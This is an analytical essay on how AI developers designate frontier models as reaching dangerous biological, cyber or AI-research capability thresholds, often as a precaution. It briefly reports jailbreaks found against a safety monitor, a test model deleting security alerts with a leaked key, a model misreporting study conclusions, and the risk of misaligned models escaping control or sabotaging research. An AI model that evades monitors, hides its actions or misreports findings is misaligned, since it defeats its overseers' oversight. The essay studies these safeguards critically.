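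OpenAI explained that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that several recent improvements could together put a model over the threshold even though each might look minor by itself. This is a sound way to avoid the mistake in Anthropic's clearance of Sonnet 4, which relied on the small difference between that model and its predecessor. But it doesn't explain why o3 wasn't designated High. If o3 was on the cusp in April, OpenAI already had to guess whether it had crossed the threshold.

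OpenAI had reason for doubt at the time. In April it reported that a version of o3 with refusals removed and browsing enabled scored 43% on the protocol questions, one point above the median expert. OpenAI later filtered out more cases in which the model might have found the answers online, and the score fell below the expert median.

Staff of the biosecurity group SecureBio found the agent roughly as good as o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from searching and combining sources, and better on tasks that did. It could also handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request. For their hardest test, they chose ten questions that require finding obscure publications and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with only a 15% chance on each question would still get four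 or more right about one time in twenty, and choosing questions that o3 was known to miss favors any other model. The agent did worse than o3 on two other sets, but during the testing it had begun to answer after a few seconds instead of researching.

The agent was probably somewhat more useful to an attacker than o3, but nobody measured the difference well. The next launch allows a cleaner comparison.

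### GPT-5: the same label for another reason

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is a system of several models. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", it has decided to treat the system's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry. It repeats that it has no definitive evidence that the model meets the threshold, which was again help for novices.

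SecureBio compared GPT-5 with o3 on full question sets, running each ten times. In the table, "pathogen" tests practical knowledge of dangerous human viruses and bacteria, and "world-class" is a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Pathogen | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
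| World-class | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on three tests and slightly above it on one. Results were similar on SecureBio's longer tasks, such as designing DNA for a virus, and its staff judged the two models broadly similar after trying to get dangerous help from both. On OpenAI's own questions about practical know-how, o3 still scored highest of all the models. If these tests measure the capability, GPT-5 was no more capable than o3, yet GPT-5 received the High designation.

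OpenAI gives its reason well into the system card, where it writes that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" and that it is applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates. Taken literally, this means GPT-5 had not reached the threshold. OpenAI was preparing for a stronger model, much as Anthropic had been when it decided to protect the successor of Sonnet 3.7 whatever the tests showed. This is sensible, but it differs from being unable to tell whether the present model is dangerous. Someone who reads only the introduction would think OpenAI had the same doubts about GPT-5 as about ChatGPT agent.

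Between April and August, therefore, OpenAI mainly changed its policy toward models near the threshold. It may also have waited until its safeguards were ready. It describes them as the result of more than a year's work, but doesn't give this as the reason for not labeling o3. Either way, the decision to label GPT-5 but not o3 reflects the company's readiness and gives the public hardly any information about the two models.

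OpenAI extended ChatGPT agent's safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model and its smaller version. It also sold access to the model through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. This was its first API release of a model treated as High in biology, and it was harder to police because OpenAI can't see who the final users are. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It said it might revoke access for developers who decline to use the identifier after repeated dangerous requests.

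### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing every test that could have cleared it

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and expected later models to reach that threshold soon. It judged the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, the same way. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it was "treating as High capability" in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

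A model meets this threshold if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark for each.

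For the first skill, OpenAI used professional capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden string. For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. For complete attacks, it used its own Cyber Range, a group of simulated networks. OpenAI says that doing very well on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The contest puzzles follow prepared paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and nobody defends the simulated networks. The three tests are therefore a rule-out evaluation in the strict sense. This designation has the clearest logic of the three, although OpenAI did not publish the pass marks.

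GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company, to run its own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, professional | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and using flaws | 75% | 72% |
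| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI says the older model fell short on consistency, the skill it pairs with CVE-Bench. If the older model missed the CVE-Bench mark, chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102.

The Cyber Range scores changed much more. GPT-5.3-Codex worked out that one server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and broke in, whereas earlier models had needed hints about memory addresses. In another scenario, it set off too many alarms, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. However, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a one-in-twenty chance on each try would pass more often than not, so a pass doesn't show that a model is consistent enough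 for a real campaign.

Irregular's results were less dramatic. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its long, multi-stage scenarios, which most resemble a real operation. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI did not treat as High in cybersecurity, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 Thinking in a different software setup, so the comparison is rough. Still, it casts some doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. According to *Cyber Safety*, a page of its developer documentation, OpenAI sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2 because that model is less capable in cybersecurity.

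The outside tests weaken any claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but they don't show that it hadn't, so "cannot rule out" fairly describes OpenAI's position.

Cyber safeguards are looser than the biological ones, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner. OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, and added monitoring. Any logged-in user has the advanced abilities by default, but frequent users of them must verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also withheld full API access at launch, which would have let customers run the model on a large scale.

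Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal attacks, which consistently defeat a model's safeguards, against GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor and found six complete ones. OpenAI decided to release the model without delay and fix these afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that worked on 78% of test requests within 200 tries. ChatGPT agent also has High safeguards, but OpenAI says it patched the universal attacks on that model before launch.

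### How the qualifier traveled

OpenAI worded its system cards carefully, but other accounts soon changed the wording. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, a Fortune article published the day after the agent's launch, wrote that OpenAI had "classified" the product as high capability. She added that the model can therefore give novices meaningful assistance with known biological or chemical threats, which presents the definition of the threshold as a fact about the model. Further down, the article correctly reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence and had acted as a precaution.

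Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that "the risk is very real", and in the same thread that the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice. The two statements are compatible, since a risk can be real even if nobody knows that the model has the capability. But the first is more likely to make headlines, which made the ambiguity easier to miss.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also left out the uncertainty in February, when he said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, wrote that OpenAI "classifies" the model as High, but included OpenAI's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI's developer documentation kept the more careful wording "treating as".

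OpenAI itself has dropped the qualifier "treated as" when describing a model. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card refers in passing to ChatGPT agent as OpenAI's "first deployment of a system at high biological capability". Six months earlier, the GPT-5 system card had called the agent the first release that OpenAI *treated* as High. The later card offers no new evidence about the agent. The remark is part of a description of monitoring software, so it was probably loose writing, but a reader cannot tell whether it reports a finding.

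OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduces the model as the company's first general-purpose model "to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". This wording describes only the protections, so it could apply whether OpenAI knows the model is dangerous or only suspects it.

### The case for acting early

Barak gave OpenAI's strongest reason in a social media post quoted by Nolan. He wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without the protections, even though the company wasn't sure it needed them. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle in biology than with nuclear weapons, so safety depends more on how scarce the knowledge is. If a model can supply that knowledge, a company that waits for proof of the danger may not get it until there is an attack.

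Teran wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She praised OpenAI for applying the label "even without definitive evidence of risk" and wanted other developers to do the same. She also praised how much OpenAI had disclosed, but questioned whether the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect an attacker. She did not ask what evidence would lead OpenAI to confirm or withdraw the label.

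"If in doubt, treat it as High" is easy to defend as a rule for switching on protections, because monitoring a model is useful even when nobody knows whether it has crossed the High threshold. The drawbacks are modest. The model will refuse to help some biologists with legitimate work, and on OpenAI's hardest cyber examples, only about a quarter of the responses the monitor flagged should have been flagged.

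The precautionary designation has done worse at informing the public. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology too, "like other recent models", and its scores on the biology questions were close to those of its immediate predecessors. The company reported no steps toward determining whether any of them could really help a novice. High labels seem to be accumulating, as one would expect if the precautionary tag mainly makes the label easier to apply. The label would not help a regulator tell which of these models was the most worrying in biology.

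### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog accused the company of ignoring an obligation that came with the model's High designation in cybersecurity. Customers could misuse a model that is very good at breaking into computers, but the model could also escape its developer's controls or sabotage the developer's research if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model on a large scale internally.

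*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had reached the High level in cybersecurity without putting these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework could give the impression that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant that they apply when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

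Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't seem ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already led international benchmarks for completing long tasks.

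The second point is more damaging because OpenAI used two standards of proof in the same document. For cyber capability, it reasoned that because the model had passed the tests, it could not rule out High and the safeguards must apply. For long-range autonomy, it reasoned that the safeguards need not apply because it had no evidence of the capability. Yet it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it described its own Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI might well have been unable to rule out long-range autonomy if it had applied the standard it used for cyber capability.

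OpenAI had monitored its models' behavior in internal coding work for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed that activity after it happened, and conceded that this kind of monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet its standard for internal use. So OpenAI's defense depends almost entirely on the claim that the safeguards were not required.

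### Whether a precautionary High carries the same duties

In this dispute, OpenAI argued about what High requires, and its note discussed the rule for models "classified as High" as though GPT-5.3-Codex were one of them. It could have argued that the duties attached to High never applied because the model had only been treated as High as a precaution and nobody had found that it was High, but it did not. Anthropic likewise didn't appeal to its precautionary wording when critics asked about its promise to define ASL-4. In practice, both companies have accepted that a precautionary designation brings the same safeguards as a confirmed one.

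It is less clear whether the law requires this. SB 53, the California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as Nolan describes it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and penalties can reach millions of dollars. The 2025 designations were made before the law took effect, so GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model "treated as High" whose label could have legal consequences when it was released.

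On this account, the duties come from the company's own framework, so the answer depends on what the framework attaches to the label. OpenAI's 2025 text requires safeguards for models that reach High, and provides no separate status for models that the company only treats as High. A company could exploit this omission by arguing that the rule never applied to a model whose capability was uncertain, and that it adopted the safeguards voluntarily. A prosecutor would reply that the company's own decision-makers placed the model at High, and that the company told the public it had activated "the associated safeguards". If it had left some of them out, that statement could be misleading. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid a legal duty by declining to finish its assessment.

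If a precautionary label exposes a company to penalties, the company has a reason not to apply one, or to rewrite its framework so that the label requires less. SB 53 allows such rewrites. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it as needed and be honest about it. OpenAI had already said that it would state its intended meaning explicitly in later versions of its framework.

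The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after an incident involving rogue OpenAI models, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards.

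## Anthropic's later models: from ruling out thresholds to judging risk

In May 2025 Anthropic called the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove them after more testing. In August it released a slightly improved model, Claude Opus 4.1. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company again applied the ASL-3 Standard "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the May document for its reasons.

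Anthropic's policy at the time required full testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, which expresses better test performance as an equivalent increase in training, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic still ran automated tests, without volunteers or expert testers, mainly to confirm that the model was well below ASL-4, the next level up. This was reasonable, since an answer about the current level would not have changed the safeguards. The doubt about Opus 4 therefore also applied to Opus 4.1.

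In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had deployed its ASL-3 filters with all its recent frontier models, and it referred to earlier models for which it "did not rule out CB-1". CB-1 is the 2026 successor to the threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed. Both describe the same help to people with a basic technical background, but CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons.

### A trial in a real laboratory

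A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 offered the best chance to settle the matter. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, the generation of Opus 4, and the other had the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with the models (four of 77) and 6.6% of those with the internet (five of 76).

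Nine finishers can't show much. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups, in percentage points, is

(5.2 − 6.6) ± 1.96 × √(5.2 × 94.8 / 77 + 6.6 × 93.4 / 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5,

or anything from 9 points worse with the models to 6 points better. Six points better would nearly double the number of novices who finish. The formula is crude when so few people succeed, but a better one would not make the interval narrow.

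Hong and colleagues also looked at the separate tasks, which more people completed, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval was wide and included no benefit. If the gain were real, it would compound over three independent steps to 1.4³ ≈ 2.7. That is close to the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for its planning trial with Opus 4, although that trial scored written plans. The finishing rates show no such compounding, but too few people finished to rule it out.

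The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 designations. About 19 in 20 novices with the models failed, which supports skeptics who say that laboratory skill is a real obstacle. But a larger sample alone would not have been enough to refute the designations, because the trial's conditions differed from those in Anthropic's 2025 threshold. The threshold assumed that people had up to a year and compared them with people using the online resources of 2023. The novices had less time, and the comparison group had the internet of 2025. Uplift can also be significant when most people still fail, because one success could be a catastrophe. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.6.

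In April Anthropic said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and of know-how that people rarely write down. But the tests it used for its CB-1 decisions in 2026 consisted of computer tasks, written plans and expert opinion, and none involved novices working in a laboratory.

### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In April it published the first system card under the new policy, version 3, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for defending software. According to the card, the older versions required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed a particular AI Safety Level, so it sorted its tests by whether they could rule a threshold in or out. Version 3 still requires Anthropic to address whether it has crossed the listed thresholds, but it also calls for more discussion of the overall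 level of risk, which depends on the models, the people who might misuse them and the safeguards together. Anthropic publishes its assessment of this overall risk in periodic Risk Reports, and each system card discusses what the new model changes.

Anthropic's wording changed with its policy, sometimes while the tests stayed the same. In May 2025, a score above 80% on the long virology tasks counted toward ruling the capability in. By April 2026, Anthropic called the same score a "benchmark of notable capability", a phrase that doesn't commit the company to a conclusion about the threshold.

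Anthropic's main reasons for the change, given in February, were that its biology results had become ambiguous and that uncertain findings did little to persuade governments. There is also a good argument that thresholds were never the right thing to measure, because a model above a threshold with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none. Anthropic applies this reasoning when it says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if its safeguards already keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing".

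This makes sense for a company deciding whether to release its own model, but outsiders need to know whether Opus 4 really could help a novice build a weapon. If it could, so could a competitor's model of similar ability, or one that anybody can download and remove the protections from. Anthropic's safeguards don't make that question less important, but under version 3 they give the company a reason to spend less time on it.

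Much of the criticism of version 3 was about pausing development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The AI newsletter Transformer titled its article on the subject *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Under the old policy, failing to rule out a threshold triggered stronger safeguards. A related objection is that an overall judgment of risk has no such trigger, so the judged risk can rise a little with each model while every step looks defensible. Anthropic itself described this danger as "frog-boiling" in 2025. A defender of the new approach can reply that the old rule had already taken effect with Opus 4, and the public learned very little from it about what the model could do.

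The first few months give some support to each side. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and it kept the new estimate in September. A label that only marks a threshold as crossed or not crossed could not have recorded that change. For known chemical and biological weapons, however, Anthropic called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" in April and "low but still not negligible" in June, while describing its June analysis as very similar to before. The June model was for general release, which may explain the difference, but Anthropic did not say so. "Low" is also no better defined than "significantly".

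### Known weapons: from "treat" to "judge"

In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, because its own markers gave conflicting results. More than a dozen specialists gave Mythos Preview a median score of 2 on a 0-to-4 scale for its help with planning a catastrophic attack. A score of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic had said that a median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability.

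The other marker was a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable.

| Help available | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
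| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Participants did significantly better with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, so its result isn't strictly comparable.

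Both exercises involved people with much more training than the threshold describes. Several specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least, so it would help a novice more than it helped them. One of them pointed out that people are also least likely to notice mistakes outside their own field.

In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had some of them lifted. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Because the model's results were strong compared with those of earlier models Anthropic had not cleared, the company said it would classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". So Anthropic kept the old burden of proof for CB-1, though its new policy gave that standard less prominence.

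Anthropic had less evidence about Claude Opus 5 in July. It ran only automated tests and reasoned that Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. This reasoning works well as a rule for keeping safeguards on, but it adds no evidence of what Opus 5 can do, because Anthropic had never established that Sonnet 4.6 had the capability.

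The wording changed on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the system card's opening summary, Anthropic wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This appears to be a confirmed designation, the first after more than a year of precautionary ones. Anthropic then wrote that it holds "this judgment" with some uncertainty, but it had also just said that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, so it isn't clear which judgment it means.

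The rest of the system card doesn't support the firmer verb. Anthropic repeats that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and again justifies its decision by comparing the model with ones it had "conservatively treated" as CB-1. After reporting the automated tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. It finally gives Mythos 5.1 the same CB-1 designation as Mythos 5, which it had only treated as CB-1.

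The evidence had hardly changed either. The virology tasks in the table are the long ones from the Opus 4 tests, where a score above 0.80 is notable. "VCT" is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts average 0.22.

| Model | Anthropic's wording | Virology task 1 | Virology task 2 | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | "Precautionary measure" | 0.86 | 0.67 | Not reported |
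| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "Hard to be confident" | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | "Treat" | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | "Treat" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "Judge" in the summary, "may cross" in the body | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The model that Anthropic "judged" to have the capability scored lower on the first task than the model Anthropic had protected as a precaution a year earlier. On everything else, it scored about the same as its immediate predecessors. The small differences on the VCT are unreliable because Anthropic updated the test before September, and the update reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

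Expert opinion had not moved toward confirmation. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. Two chemists considered it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third scored it 0. Testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This counts against a CB-1 designation, which concerns people who don't know enough to challenge the model.

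The change of verb therefore doesn't reflect new evidence. It may be loose drafting, since summaries have differed from the main text before. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 system card, which had described the risk from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", as in the main text. The September summary also paraphrases the threshold loosely, as meaningful help to synthesize a known weapon. The full definition requires significant help to make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. It is easier to be confident that a model meets the looser version.

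Anthropic's staff may also have become convinced over the year that their models can do this, which would not be unreasonable after so many near misses. But someone who read only the summary would think the company had answered the question it left open in May 2025, when the evidence in the same document shows only that the models may be able to do this.

### Novel weapons: stronger safeguards without the label

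For CB-2, Anthropic stated that its models had not crossed the threshold but strengthened the safeguards anyway. This was nearly the opposite of what it had done with Opus 4.

In April, Anthropic defined CB-2 as significant help to threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, in making and using weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help simply by making such teams more productive. Anthropic said it had meant greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text.

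By June it had done so. The new definition requires a model to be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet this definition, but called the judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border.

Anthropic's strongest evidence for the capability was an exercise on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outperformed all three teams with one. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, experts found that Mythos 5 rarely offered a truly new idea and tended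 to build on a user's flawed plan instead of challenging it. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work.

The redefinition affected the result. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances. This description is very close to the April definition. Anthropic had announced the revision before it published these results, and a threshold that many ordinary models had already crossed would have been useless. But it is awkward that the first model to come near the threshold was assessed against a new definition, even if the reasons for the change were good.

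<br>

Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding filters to Fable 5 that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older model. It also began setting up a program to give vetted scientists access to the model's full abilities. It kept its protection against theft at ASL-3, while accepting that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

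Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to apply the next level's safeguards to a model this close to the threshold. In 2026 it could record "does not cross" and choose which protections to add, with no level of protection fixed in advance. The public got a clearer statement than a "precautionary" designation and a frank account of the doubts behind it, but not the warning that a designation is supposed to give.

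When a model is this close to the threshold, small pieces of evidence can decide which protections it gets. In July, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the automated tests of novel biology, but Anthropic gave it only the older ASL-3 protections. The company argued that Mythos 5 was still stronger on long, open-ended work, citing a protein design experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a closely related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 after giving up on part of the goal, and the other delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours.

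That compares one run with two, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done such experiments at scale. Opus 5 also did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures when both could learn from earlier attempts, so the conclusion is plausible. But this is little evidence for applying lighter safeguards to a model that performed just as well on the standard tests.

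In September, Anthropic "determined" that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, without the hesitation it had shown in June. This time, teams with plant experts scored slightly higher than the others in the rice exercise, though graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts. The model's weaknesses remained, and Anthropic had found two more, including a tendency to misreport the conclusions of published studies. Anthropic kept the wider biological safeguards, which it called conservative.

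### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic had first tried this approach, applying protections without making the designation, with its threshold for AI research. In 2025, a model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to assess new dangers.

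Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations made up of research tasks. One task asked models to make a program run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup was equivalent to about eight hours of human work. Opus 4.1 reached 58-fold in August 2025, Opus 4.5 reached 252-fold that November, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold in April 2026. Results also depended heavily on the setup. Opus 4.6, which came out between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, reached 190-fold with the standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version.

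By April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all these tasks, as the models just before it had done. The tests no longer gave any evidence that its models were below the threshold. This is the middle zone again, but the question is harder to settle. Evaluators can test for CB-1 by sending a novice into a laboratory, whereas the only decisive test for automated research would be to replace the researchers and see what happens.

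With Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that went beyond it, and to make each report meet its policy's standard for models above the threshold. That standard mainly required a written case that the company understood the dangers from a misaligned model and had them under control. Anthropic published such a report when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, alongside its hedged finding that the model did not cross the threshold. It chose to do the work required above the threshold rather than rely on a doubtful judgment that the model fell below it.

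This has clear advantages over a precautionary label. The safety work gets done without anyone having to prove that it is required, and the company gains nothing by delaying the decision. Outsiders also get an argument they can check for mistakes, which a precautionary label alone doesn't provide.

But the report addresses only the risk that a model might secretly sabotage the work it is given. Anthropic had also set the threshold because rapid automated progress could outpace its ability to evaluate models, which could happen just as easily without sabotage. The public also never learned whether AI could do a junior researcher's job, which governments and workers might want to know for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

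Version 3 of the policy split the old threshold's concerns in two. One new threshold, which Anthropic describes as similar in spirit to the old one, covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly do serious harm if misaligned. Anthropic stated that this threshold applied to Mythos Preview and, in a footnote, that it would probably include several past models. The company had struggled for months to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold. Applying the new threshold was easier, partly because it depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do.

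The other threshold covers automated research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. To look for such a speedup, Anthropic tracks a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic explains that the score can rule out a speedup caused by AI, because no such speedup can have happened if overall progress has not accelerated. If progress has accelerated, the cause still has to be investigated.

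Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, so the measure could not rule the threshold out. Anthropic attributed the gain to causes other than AI-assisted research and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders can do little to check that explanation because it depends on what went into the model's training.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic correctly observed that the score was again above the historical trend but on roughly the same path as models since Mythos Preview, with no "further acceleration". This doesn't rule out a doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, because if AI had doubled the pace in the spring and kept it there, later models would also follow a steady, steeper path. Anthropic's stronger evidence is its internal data, which it says show no sustained doubling due to AI, and its staff's experience that the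 model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Much of the data is redacted from the public Risk Report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did its own testing, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic also acknowledged early signs of a possible acceleration. Ten weeks later, in the stock-market filing that Zinner quoted, it declared the threshold met.

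## Google's early warning alerts

When a Gemini model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines it more closely and decides whether it has reached the critical capability level. The company can therefore publish a warning without claiming that the model has reached that level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of its policy, describes alert thresholds as "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next full assessment. A CCL is a critical capability level. Test scores, expert judgment or both can trigger an alert, which means the model is close enough to the level that the company worries it may reach it in the months ahead. The company judges separately whether the present model has reached the level. Since late 2025 it has had three possible findings: the model has reached the level, it has not, or Google DeepMind "cannot rule out"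 that it has. The third is a precautionary designation, like the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4. An alert can accompany any of the three findings.

### The first alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity, in the first half of 2025. The critical capability level at the time described a model that significantly helps with high-impact cyberattacks and makes them at least ten times cheaper. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level.

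The public had trouble following this at first. Fortune reported that AI governance experts criticized Google for releasing the model without documentation of its safety tests, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. When Google published a six-page model card, Kevin Bankston, an AI adviser, called its safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson said that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report.

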